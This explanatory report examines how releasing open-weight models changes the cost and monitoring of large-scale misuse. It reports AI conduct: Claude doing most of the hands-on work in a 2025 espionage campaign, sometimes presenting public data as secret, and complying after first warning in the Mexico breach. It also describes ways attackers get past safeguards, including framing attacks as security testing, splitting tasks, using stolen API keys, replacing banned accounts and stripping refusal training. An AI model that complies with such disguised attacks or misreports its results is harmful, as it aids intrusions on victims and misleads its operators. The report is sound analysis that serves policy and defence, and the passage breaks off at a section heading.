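# How the release of open-weight AI models affects the cost and monitoring of large-scale misuse

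## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through its developer or partners the developer has chosen. People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is loose usage because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and some, including Meta, attach licence conditions. The distinction matters little for misuse, because people can misuse a model with only its weights.

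The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of downloadable ones. The concern is large-scale misuse, meaning fraud, hacking or abuse that one person can repeat thousands of times by automating the work. Publishing a model's weights changes how much each attempt costs and who can see it, but does not in itself make the model more capable.

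### Tokens, memory and prices

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To answer a request, a computer loads the weights into memory, splits the request into tokens and calculates how likely each possible next token is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This choice usually involves some chance, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time.

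Every token the model writes takes another pass through the model. Companies that sell access therefore charge by the token, and commonly charge five or six times as much for output as for input, according to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026). *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) lists 2025 prices from $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 to $15 and $75 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

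Someone who runs a model at home pays no fee per token but needs enough memory to hold the weights. Each weight usually takes two bytes, the figure *From Hype to ROI* (2026) uses in its cost formula, so a model with 30 billion weights needs 60 gigabytes. Storing the weights less precisely cuts that by at least half. Pan and colleagues fitted 30-billion-weight models this way onto one consumer graphics card that cost about $2,000. Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, needed sixteen data-centre cards costing $240,000 in total.

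### Who stands between the user and the model

A provider runs a model and answers other people's requests to it. The provider of a closed model is the developer or a partner the developer chooses. Many companies also provide hosted open-weight models, which they run on their own machines and sell access to. In local deployment, the user runs the model on machines they own or rent, and no provider sees the requests. A company that rents out the machines knows it has a customer, but it does not answer the requests and would not ordinarily read them.

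| | Closed model | Hosted open-weight model | Local deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the requests | The developer or its partner | The hosting company | Only the user |
| Who can ban a user | The developer or its partner | The hosting company, from its own service | Nobody |
| Who can repair a safeguard | The developer, for all users at once | The hosting company, for its own customers | Only the user, who can equally well remove it |
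| Who can withdraw the model | The developer | The hosting company, from its own service | Nobody |

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse, and where it is applied matters a good deal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set for an imaginary closed developer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Identity checks make it hard to open a second account. Automatic classifiers screen each request and answer, block the harmful ones and keep a record. The developer suspends, then warns, then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and in serious cases staff report them to the authorities. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and updates its defences every 24 hours.

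Of these safeguards, only refusal training is in the weights. The rest is provider monitoring, meaning the logging, screening, investigation and banning that a company does around a model, and none of it comes with a download. Some developers publish filters alongside their weights, but users can leave them switched off. Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and people can remove the training cheaply. A copy altered in this way is a stripped model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can do this work and put the result online for ordinary users to download, so the skill required is not much of a barrier to anyone else.

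When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses many controls over every downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that attacks become harder to attribute. When the activity happens on a private machine and leaves no log with a provider, an investigator has trouble tying an attack to a particular model.

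Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model from use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that OpenAI made to GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025. Outside testers then found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI had no such option after it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b that August, and people were soon downloading that model more than three million times a month.

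The release of a model's weights can be partly reversed, because model libraries, the websites that store weights for download, can take a model down. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the UK government's body for testing AI, lists halting downloads as a way to slow the spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from these libraries as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. A determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved. Similarly, a developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

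Hosted open-weight models fall between closed models and locally run ones in how well they can be monitored. A hosting company can keep records and refuse customers just as a closed developer can, and some developers host their own open-weight models. But a banned customer can take the same model to another host or run it at home. Closed developers also miss some misuse, because jailbreaks get past their screening and, as Tse and colleagues note, they see little of what customers do with the answers. Running a model locally hides only the requests, so the bank, email service or company under attack can still notice what reaches it.

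Developers and governments can do little once a model's weights are published, so the main decisions come before release. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other tools already allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a series of releases may add a large risk in total even if each adds only a little. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires extra precautions or withholds release. A compute threshold is the number of training operations at which legal requirements apply to a model. In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps and publishes the weights only after a period of limited use or testing.

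### Why developers publish weights anyway

The most obvious benefit is privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient records to an outside company, and the model works without an internet connection. The same privacy troubles investigators, because a fraudster who runs the model locally also keeps their requests hidden from the provider. No one has a way to publish weights that protects patient records without also hiding the fraudster's requests.

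Published weights help researchers because some work, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer, can't be done without them. Casper and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with the risks, give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, and testers can attack a model with the same tools a criminal would use. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but published weights let small organisations, such as universities and start-ups, adapt one to a neglected language or a specialised job without paying that sum.

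Independence from suppliers has recently become a more prominent argument for open weights. A supplier can change its model, prices or terms. Three companies handle about 88% of US enterprises' use of AI models through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose writer works for the AI company Reflection and so has an interest in the matter. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a government, which can run gpt-oss on a classified network cut off from the internet without negotiating a usage policy.

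Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) makes many of these points, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. The signatories add that open weights lower costs, because a business can keep the expensive frontier models for the tasks that need them, and increase competition, which pushes prices down. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

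The letter's most disputed claim is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in the same month, agreed with much of the letter and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he did not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defence against it takes years.

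The two sides are partly talking about different things. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it. The case for open weights is fairly strong there, although a defender could also buy access to a closed model. That case does not carry over to fields where repair is slow. According to Tse and colleagues, open weights lower the total risk only if defenders adapt faster than the models improve and attackers obtain them. Amodei wants to settle the question case by case, by testing both open and closed models before release.

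### A simple model of what misuse costs

How much does it matter to a criminal that nobody is watching? A little arithmetic helps. Suppose that each attempt at some harmful goal costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent of one another. It then takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success, so the expected spending per success is

*c* / *p*.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio, which is not specific to misuse, to compare models on ordinary problems in mathematics and science. The paper calculates *c* by multiplying the number of tokens in an average attempt by the price per token and adding any other charges, and it estimates *p* by running the model many times.

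A second formula gives the chance of at least one success within *n* attempts. All *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Repeated search means running a model many times on the same goal and keeping the attempts that succeed. In hacking, the goal is often an exploit, which is a program or input that uses a software flaw to do something the software should not allow.

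In a hypothetical campaign, each attempt costs $10 and succeeds with probability *p* = 0.05. The expected cost per success is $200. Twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 59 attempts raise it to 95%.

Now put a provider in the way. It flags each attempt with probability *d* and closes the account, and a new account costs *a*, which covers whatever the user needs to get past the identity checks. Expected spending per success becomes

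(*c* + *da*) / *p*.

If *d* is 0.2 and *a* is $100, the user still needs an average of twenty attempts per success, which cost $200 in total. He also loses an average of four accounts, which cost $400 to replace. Each success therefore costs him an average of $600 with monitoring and $200 without it.

Monitoring multiplies the cost by 1 + *da*/*c*, which is three in this example and higher when attempts are cheaper. The expected $20 for replacing accounts would add only 2% to the cost of a $1,000 attempt, but it would make a ten-cent attempt about two hundred times as expensive. Account bans therefore raise costs proportionally most for people who make many cheap attempts, as large-scale misuse usually involves, and hardly at all for someone who makes a few expensive ones.

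A flag may also have worse consequences than a lost account. Suppose the first one ends the campaign, because the provider has identified the person or the police have. The campaign continues after an attempt only if the attempt neither succeeded nor drew a flag, and that happens with probability 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. The chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)) = 0.05 / 0.24,

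or about 21%. Such a campaign lasts about four attempts on average and costs some $42, so money is not what stops it. On his own machine the same user can carry on until he succeeds.

These formulas assume that a flagged attempt can still succeed, as it could if the provider noticed it only afterwards. If a flag blocks the answer immediately, as with the classifiers of Clymer and colleagues, and attempts that would succeed are as likely to be flagged as those that would fail, the chance of success per attempt drops to 0.04. Expected spending then rises to $750 if accounts can be replaced, and the chance of ever succeeding falls to 17% if one flag ends all further attempts.

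The burden that safeguards place on misuse can be measured in time as well as money. Clymer and colleagues ask how many hours safeguards add to a novice's attempt and compare the result with how long novices are willing to keep trying. They also propose a way to measure how much time account bans add. One group of testers tries to get harmful answers and is told when it would have been banned, but keeps its account. A separate group tries to get past the identity checks, and the developer adds the time this takes to the first group's total for every ban. A criminal who could afford $600 might well lack the patience to get past the identity checks after four bans.

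The comparison so far assumes that the open-weight model is as good as the closed one, but a less reliable open-weight model could cost the same to misuse. At $10 an attempt and with no monitoring, a model that succeeds one time in sixty costs $600 per success, the same as the monitored closed model in the example, despite being only a third as reliable.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

If a model cannot do a task, its probability of success, *p*, is zero, and repeated attempts do not help. The expected cost of a success is then infinite whatever the budget, as Erol and colleagues note. Removing the provider does not make the model able to do the task either. Any assessment of misuse therefore has to establish what a model can do before it considers cost and visibility.

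Assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed also overstates the attacker's chances. A model may make the same mistake every time, and a target that notices the first attempts may fix the flaw. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test in which AI agents build visual software, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% of 29 game tasks on the first try, 58.6% within two tries and 62.1% within three. If the tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have solved about 76% within three. It solved ten of the tasks every time and never solved eleven, so extra tries made no difference on 21 of the 29.

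An average success rate hides such a split. If half the targets have a 10% chance of falling to each attempt and the other half have none, the average is 5%, as in the example above. But twenty attempts on a randomly chosen target will succeed at least once 44% of the time, not the 64% expected if every target had a 5% chance, and no number of attempts can raise the figure above 50%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows more generally that replacing mixed difficulty with its average always makes repetition look more effective than it is. Repeated failures on a target also raise the expected cost of succeeding with the next attempt, which *The Retry Tax* (2026) distinguishes from the average cost of a success. After twenty failures, the target is probably one of the impossible ones, and the next attempt's expected cost per success has risen from $200 to about $920.

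Very hard problems make repeated attempts less effective, even when none is impossible. If each attempt has a fixed 5% chance of success, roughly every fourteen further attempts halve the chance that all have failed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that when many of the problems have a tiny chance of success, each halving instead requires multiplying the total number of attempts by some factor, which is four in a moderately bad case.

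How much this protects anyone depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who must break into one particular company cannot switch to an easier target. A fraudster who will take anybody's money can drop difficult targets after one try, so his cost stays close to $200. Both also need a cheap way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) assumes a perfect checker, which is realistic for an exploit that either runs or does not, but much less realistic for advice that the user cannot judge.

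Local deployment has costs that *c* leaves out. The user must first buy hardware, which sits idle when there is nothing to run, whereas a busy provider spreads its machines over many customers. Pan and colleagues calculated how long a legitimate business would take to recover the purchase through saved fees. The time ranged from about nine days to three months for small models, but was almost six years for Kimi-K2 when compared with the price of GPT-5. Users can rent machines instead. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the rent for Kimi-K2 at $29,000 a month, or $6,500 for a less precise version. It also reports that companies hosting open models for many customers typically charge much less per token than closed services such as ChatGPT and Claude, so a light user can get a low price without private hardware. A request to a large model can therefore easily cost a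 light user more on private hardware than through a provider.

Small models that are always busy cost less to run locally than through a commercial service. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured running costs, excluding hardware, of half a cent or less per million tokens for short requests on consumer graphics cards, at most one-fortieth of the price of the cheapest class of commercial services. Producing simple text in enormous quantities, whether product descriptions or fraudulent messages, is about the best case for local deployment.

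The illustration can also include the fixed cost of hardware. Monitoring added $400 to each success, so if an attempt at home also costs $10 to run, a $2,000 card pays for itself after five successes, a $30,000 pair of data-centre cards after 75, and the $240,000 set for Kimi-K2 after 600. Someone who wants to succeed only once therefore has little reason to buy hardware, while even the most expensive set is worth the money for someone who plans to succeed a thousand times.

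The price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If the cost of an attempt in the example fell from $10 to $1, an unmonitored success would cost $20 instead of $200. A monitored success would still cost $420, nearly all of it for new accounts. As models get cheaper, the provider's monitoring accounts for a larger share of the cost of misuse, and users who run the weights themselves avoid that share.

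## Closed models: an espionage campaign caught in 2025 and a model withdrawn in 2026

A provider's monitoring adds more to the cost of misuse the more often it catches people. Two events at Anthropic show some of what a company can do while it still holds the weights. In 2025 Anthropic found spies using Claude to break into other organisations, and banned them. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same night.

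### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the activity and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

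The group got past Claude's refusal training by passing the attack off as security testing and splitting it into tasks that each looked harmless. According to Anthropic's full report, the activity went on for so long that it eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, stopping for human approval at perhaps four to six points. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.)

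Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the job would have taken about ten people without Claude. But people still had to build the software that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part, and check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. Each attempt therefore cost more than the price of its tokens.

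Anthropic warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, passed information to the authorities, improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and published its account on 13 November. The warnings probably mattered at least as much as the bans, because banning an intruder from Claude does not remove them from a network they have already entered. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had handed its network access to other teams.

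The logs also helped identify the group. Klein said its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic would have had no such logs if the group had run a model locally.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group would normally build something in-house, and suggested that this one used Claude because it wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude did the work better than anything the group could run privately. If so, the group accepted the risk of detection to get a more capable model, and it would not have to take that risk once somebody published the weights of an equally capable one.

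### What outsiders could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but pointed out that readers could not tell which tasks AI had speeded up or how often people had stepped in. The analyst Jeremy Kirk said in Information Age that he would have liked to hear from one of the thirty targets.

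Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This helps those firms, but everyone else has only Anthropic's word for the 80 to 90% figure. Most information about provider monitoring is similarly hard to check, because the provider holds the logs and decides what to publish. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 lists indicators for several campaigns, which partly addresses Beaumont's complaint.

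### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) was reporting the shutdown by 12:25 am the next day.

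The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so most of what is known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration. The eight included Kimi K2.7, which is from the same family as the open-weight Kimi-K2, and Anthropic's own older model, Haiku 4.5.

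If those tests are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk, and attackers could get most of what the shutdown denied them elsewhere. The government evidently disagreed. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, blamed Anthropic for declining to fix the problem on the government's terms.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Sivesind puts the number at about a hundred, largely infrastructure operators, federal agencies and security firms. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly nineteen days after it was withdrawn. While it was unavailable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and everyone who used Fable 5 after its return got the version with this classifier.

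Nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 in this way. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, opened the model to subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order against Anthropic, and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and pass on the model, and Z.ai advertised it as having "no regional limits".

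If a government had wanted GLM-5.2 withdrawn a week later, Z.ai could have closed its service, and Hugging Face, the model library that hosted the weights, could have removed the files. Copies people had already downloaded would have remained. The model takes up 1.51 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, although running it takes far more expensive equipment. Other companies could also keep selling access, and NVIDIA began offering GLM-5.2 on its site on 2 July.

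Withdrawing a model also harms people who have done nothing wrong. An order about foreigners also cut off Anthropic's American customers, including security teams that used Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. In *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, a security researcher told Axios that restricting the best US models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what is coming. A business that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines does not face this kind of shutdown.

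### How often providers ban accounts

Government orders are rare, and most of the control a provider exercises is routine. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the steps. Leads come from automatic detection, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards. This work requires records, so Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy it admits has hurt it somewhat with customers.

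The company also reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The nearly eightfold rise within the last year is hard to interpret. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and one operator may hold thousands of accounts. They also exclude misuse that Anthropic failed to notice, so the rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

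In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, and the share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used only 30 recognised hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than some low-risk users had tried. The group stood out because it chained the steps together so that Claude could carry them out with little supervision. A filter that judges one request at a time would struggle to detect this pattern, but an investigator who can see an account's whole history has a better chance.

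### Campaigns spread over many accounts and companies

A banned user can return with a new account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for its own models. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. This was copying rather than an attack, but a criminal could replace banned accounts in the same way.

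A ban adds little to the cost of misuse when replacement accounts are cheap. In the earlier example, monitoring tripled the expected cost of a success from $200 to $600 because each new account cost $100. If fraudulent accounts sold in bulk for $1 each, monitoring would raise the expected cost only to $204.

Some attackers avoid opening accounts by stealing other people's API keys, the secret codes a provider uses to identify and bill a customer. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. He targeted 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The owners paid for his tokens, and his traffic appeared under their names. At least until somebody notices, using a closed model with a stolen key may be cheaper than running an open-weight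 model on rented machines, and almost as private.

Other operations divide the work among several companies' models. In one network of fake dating apps, Claude posed as invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, while other developers' models suggested replies for hired workers and produced pictures. No single conversation revealed the fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that operators may use different models at different stages, so each provider sees only its own part. Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with the other companies, but this would not have helped with any part of the work that ran locally.

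### Attacks found after the damage

Between December 2025 and January 2026, somebody used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies and steal 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026). Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

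Staff at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the attack while testing new ways to search for threats, heise online's *Claude* reports. They found publicly accessible evidence that included the attacker's long conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts, but the attacker had already taken the data. An attacker who used a local model and was equally careless with his files could be found in the same way, but could not be banned from using the model.

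Providers often learn of misuse from outside tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian scam operation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. A research group that tracks Russia's Wagner organisation led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip is more useful to a provider than to most other recipients because the provider can look up everything else the account has done.

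Even good detection may be too slow to prevent a theft. The September 2026 report describes an intruder who went from one stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigation like the ten-day one in 2025 cannot stop a theft that fast, although it may protect the next victim. To stop the theft, a safeguard has to block requests as they arrive.

A provider has more time to stop propaganda, because it can see the text before the audience does. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency had used to fill about seventy fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Most of them had attracted few readers. Anthropic attributes this to early disruption, but the articles might have attracted few readers anyway.

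### False alarms

Immediately blocking requests creates a different problem, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Fable 5's classifiers block exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. Both are ordinary work for security professionals. Anthropic intends to keep blocking both in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts. It also blocks many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and the classifier it added during the June suspension flags still more routine coding and debugging.

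Some false alarms are unavoidable when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious requests and 999 innocent ones, so about nine in ten flagged requests would be innocent. Checking who customers are can help. Guru and colleagues describe a verification programme that lets defenders do some of the riskier work with Anthropic's models, but they have to give up some privacy and convenience.

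Strict safeguards do seem to deter some people. Anthropic says that Z.ai's researchers tried to collect Fable 5's answers to hacking problems, gave up, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in the September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the months that the report covers. Attackers may also have switched to other models, as Z.ai did, and a penetration tester whom Fable 5 turns away can do the same.

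## Child sexual abuse imagery made with locally run image generators

The longest-running case of misuse without a provider involves image generators. In August 2022 Stability AI, a London company, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into an image. During training, the model learns to remove random noise that the developers have added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. The model was a download of a few gigabytes and ran on a home computer with a good graphics card.

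Two leading rivals, OpenAI's DALL-E and Midjourney, ran only on company servers, where staff could block words, screen pictures and close accounts. Stability AI supplied a filter for sexual images with its model, and a licence that forbade exploiting minors. But the filter was separate software that users could switch off, and the company could not enforce the licence against people whose requests never left their own machines. Users could also train the model further on pictures they chose, and some offenders trained it on abuse images.

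Stability AI tried to fix the problem by leaving pornography out of the training images for its next version, released that autumn. Offenders complained that the new model was much harder to misuse, but they could keep using the old one.

### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures listed in LAION-5B, a collection of almost six billion web links to captioned images that the German non-profit LAION had compiled automatically. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images.

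Possessing such pictures is a crime even for most researchers, so Thiel did not view them. He selected links that LAION's software had rated probably unsafe, then used matching services to compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations, mainly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed 1,008 of them.

LAION withdrew the collection that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that child protection organisations had helped it identify. Around the same time, Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed an early version of the model from its Hugging Face page. Saved copies of the original collection and the model remained.

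The confirmed links were only about one in six million of those on the list, and a generator can produce abuse images without having learned from any. A model that has learned the concepts of a child and of sexual activity separately can combine them unless safeguards prevent it, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Cleaning the list therefore spared victims further use of their pictures but did little to limit what the models could make.

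### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. Its first large count of AI-generated images appears in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Staff identified every AI-generated image that users posted in September 2023 to one forum on the dark web, which people reach with special software that hides their identity and location.

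Staff set aside 9,146 of the 20,254 images because they showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on the other 11,108, about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,562 to be criminal and realistic enough to count as photographs, and another 416 to be criminal but unrealistic.

The two groups fall under different British laws. A 1978 law covers any indecent image of a child that looks like a photograph, so prosecutors don't have to prove whether it was made with a camera or a computer. A 2009 law covers drawings, cartoons and similar pictures, and carries shorter sentences. Analysts also estimate the child's age and grade realistic images by severity. The foundation cautioned that it had studied only one forum, where a few regular users had posted many of the pictures in large batches.

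The Internet Watch Foundation's later counts cover what it finds across the internet in its ordinary work, so they cannot be compared directly with the forum study. The foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists 42 web addresses with realistic AI-generated abuse images in 2023. Reports containing such material rose to 193 in 2024 and 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

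A single report can contain one picture or hundreds, and the number of pictures has changed differently from the number of reports. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images apparently fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

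The number of still images has since risen again. The foundation assessed 6,310 as criminal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for 2025 of 4,512. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

These figures cover only the material analysts found, which depends on where they looked. The foundation is not allowed to investigate private file-sharing networks or encrypted chats, and it cannot see images that stay on the creator's computer. Its staff may also mistake a convincing AI image for a photograph. AI material remains a small share of the abuse imagery they handle, but the true amount is probably well above the count.

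Many of the pictures harm identifiable people. Analysts often recognise an image as artificial only because they know the victim and know the scene never took place. One woman, whom the foundation calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained models on photographs of her and given the models away.

### Why these offenders avoid providers

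In its 2023 study, the foundation found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make images "offline, with no opportunity for detection". By 2026, it called open models offenders' "tool of choice". Some dark web forums ban members who try to make abuse images with hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because members worry that a company will keep records and that the police could trace them.

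This is unusually direct evidence that provider monitoring deters people. Each extra image costs almost nothing to make at home, so the main deterrent to using a closed model is the risk of arrest. If a provider had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing each criminal request, independent of the others, someone who made a thousand would still have a 63% chance of being noticed at least once.

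The spies who used Claude in 2025 accepted monitoring, probably to get a better model. Image offenders have had less reason to do so. Open image generators trail the best commercial ones by several months, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, but most of the images in the 2023 forum study were already realistic enough to legally count as photographs. Once a freely available model is good enough for a crime, improvements in closed models give offenders little reason to accept monitoring.

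However, the evidence comes mainly from people who discuss their methods on specialised forums, who are likely to be more careful and more skilled than other offenders. It is much less informative about people who misuse phone apps.

### Finding offenders without a provider's logs

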